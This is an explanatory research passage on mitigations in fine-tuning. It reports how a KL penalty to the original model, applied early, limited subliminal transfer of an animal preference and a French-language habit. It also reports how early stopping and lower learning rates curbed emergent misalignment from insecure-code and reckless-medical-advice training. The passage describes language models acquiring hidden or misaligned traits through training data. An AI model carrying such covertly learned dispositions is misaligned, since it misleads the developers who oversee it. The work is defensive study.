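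In one experiment, researchers added a KL penalty toward the original model, keeping its weight λ at 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then lowering it steadily to zero. Across five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the average rise in the probability of naming the target animal from 3.0 to 0.2 percentage points with number sequences, and from 3.3 to 0.9 with mathematics problems. Mathematics accuracy improved by 22.2 points with the penalty and 23.0 without it, although Llama 3 8B's gain was 7.3 points smaller with the penalty.

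This penalty runs from the reference model to the student, the reverse of the usual direction, and has a different optimum. If d is the distribution of the next token in the training data, the best prediction is

π = (d + λ · π_ref) / (1 + λ)

The student should learn a weighted average of the data and its old behaviour. At λ = 1 the two have equal weight, and at λ = 0.1 the data have 91% of it. If the reference model gives a token a 20% probability and the data never contain it, the student should still give it 10% at λ = 1. This average is only approximate here because Yanagisawa and colleagues computed the penalty on flattened versions of both distributions.

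The experiments also tested constant values of λ from 0.0001 to 10. As a strong penalty was weakened, mathematics accuracy recovered first and began to level off while the animal preference was still growing. A moderate penalty could therefore keep most of the useful learning and block much of the unwanted preference.

To compare schedules on a more visible trait, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics solutions that a different model had written in French. They then asked it unrelated questions in English:

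| Penalty | Answers in French, average during training | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Full in the first pass, then falling to zero | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Rising from zero | 4.3% | 41.2% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

Applying a penalty in only the first of three passes was enough to keep French rare. Even if the model had given no French answers during the first pass, the average rate of French answers over the other two would be only about 11%. Misalignment returned rapidly in Soligo's experiment, but the traits and training data were different, so the two results do not conflict.

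The evidence against late penalties is weaker. A penalty in the last pass cannot lower the amount of French in the two passes before it, so the 39.1% average does not show how much French remained at the end. The lower mathematics accuracy is a clearer disadvantage. Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably transmit misalignment in this way, so their results concern preferences and style, not safety. Because they used supervised fine-tuning throughout, the results also do not show that an early penalty would work in preference tuning.

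### Stopping before the damage

Stopping training early can also prevent emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout supervised fine-tuning and looked for the last one with no statistically significant misalignment compared with a model trained on secure code. In five of the seven insecure-code runs where misalignment appeared, this checkpoint had already learned at least 90% of the task. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%.

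Early stopping worked less well when the training data were closer to the behaviour being tested. When trained on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, after learning an average of only 39% of the task. No model learned 90% of the task while remaining aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein had no access to checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they instead trained it on insecure code at 3% of the default learning rate. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

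In the subliminal-learning experiments, Yanagisawa and colleagues used early stopping, but the student had already picked up the animal preference by the time the loss on held-out data leveled off, usually near the end of the first pass. Schreiber and Goldstein chose their checkpoints by testing for misalignment directly. This works only for dispositions a developer knows to test for, whereas a KL penalty can restrain changes nobody thought to measure.
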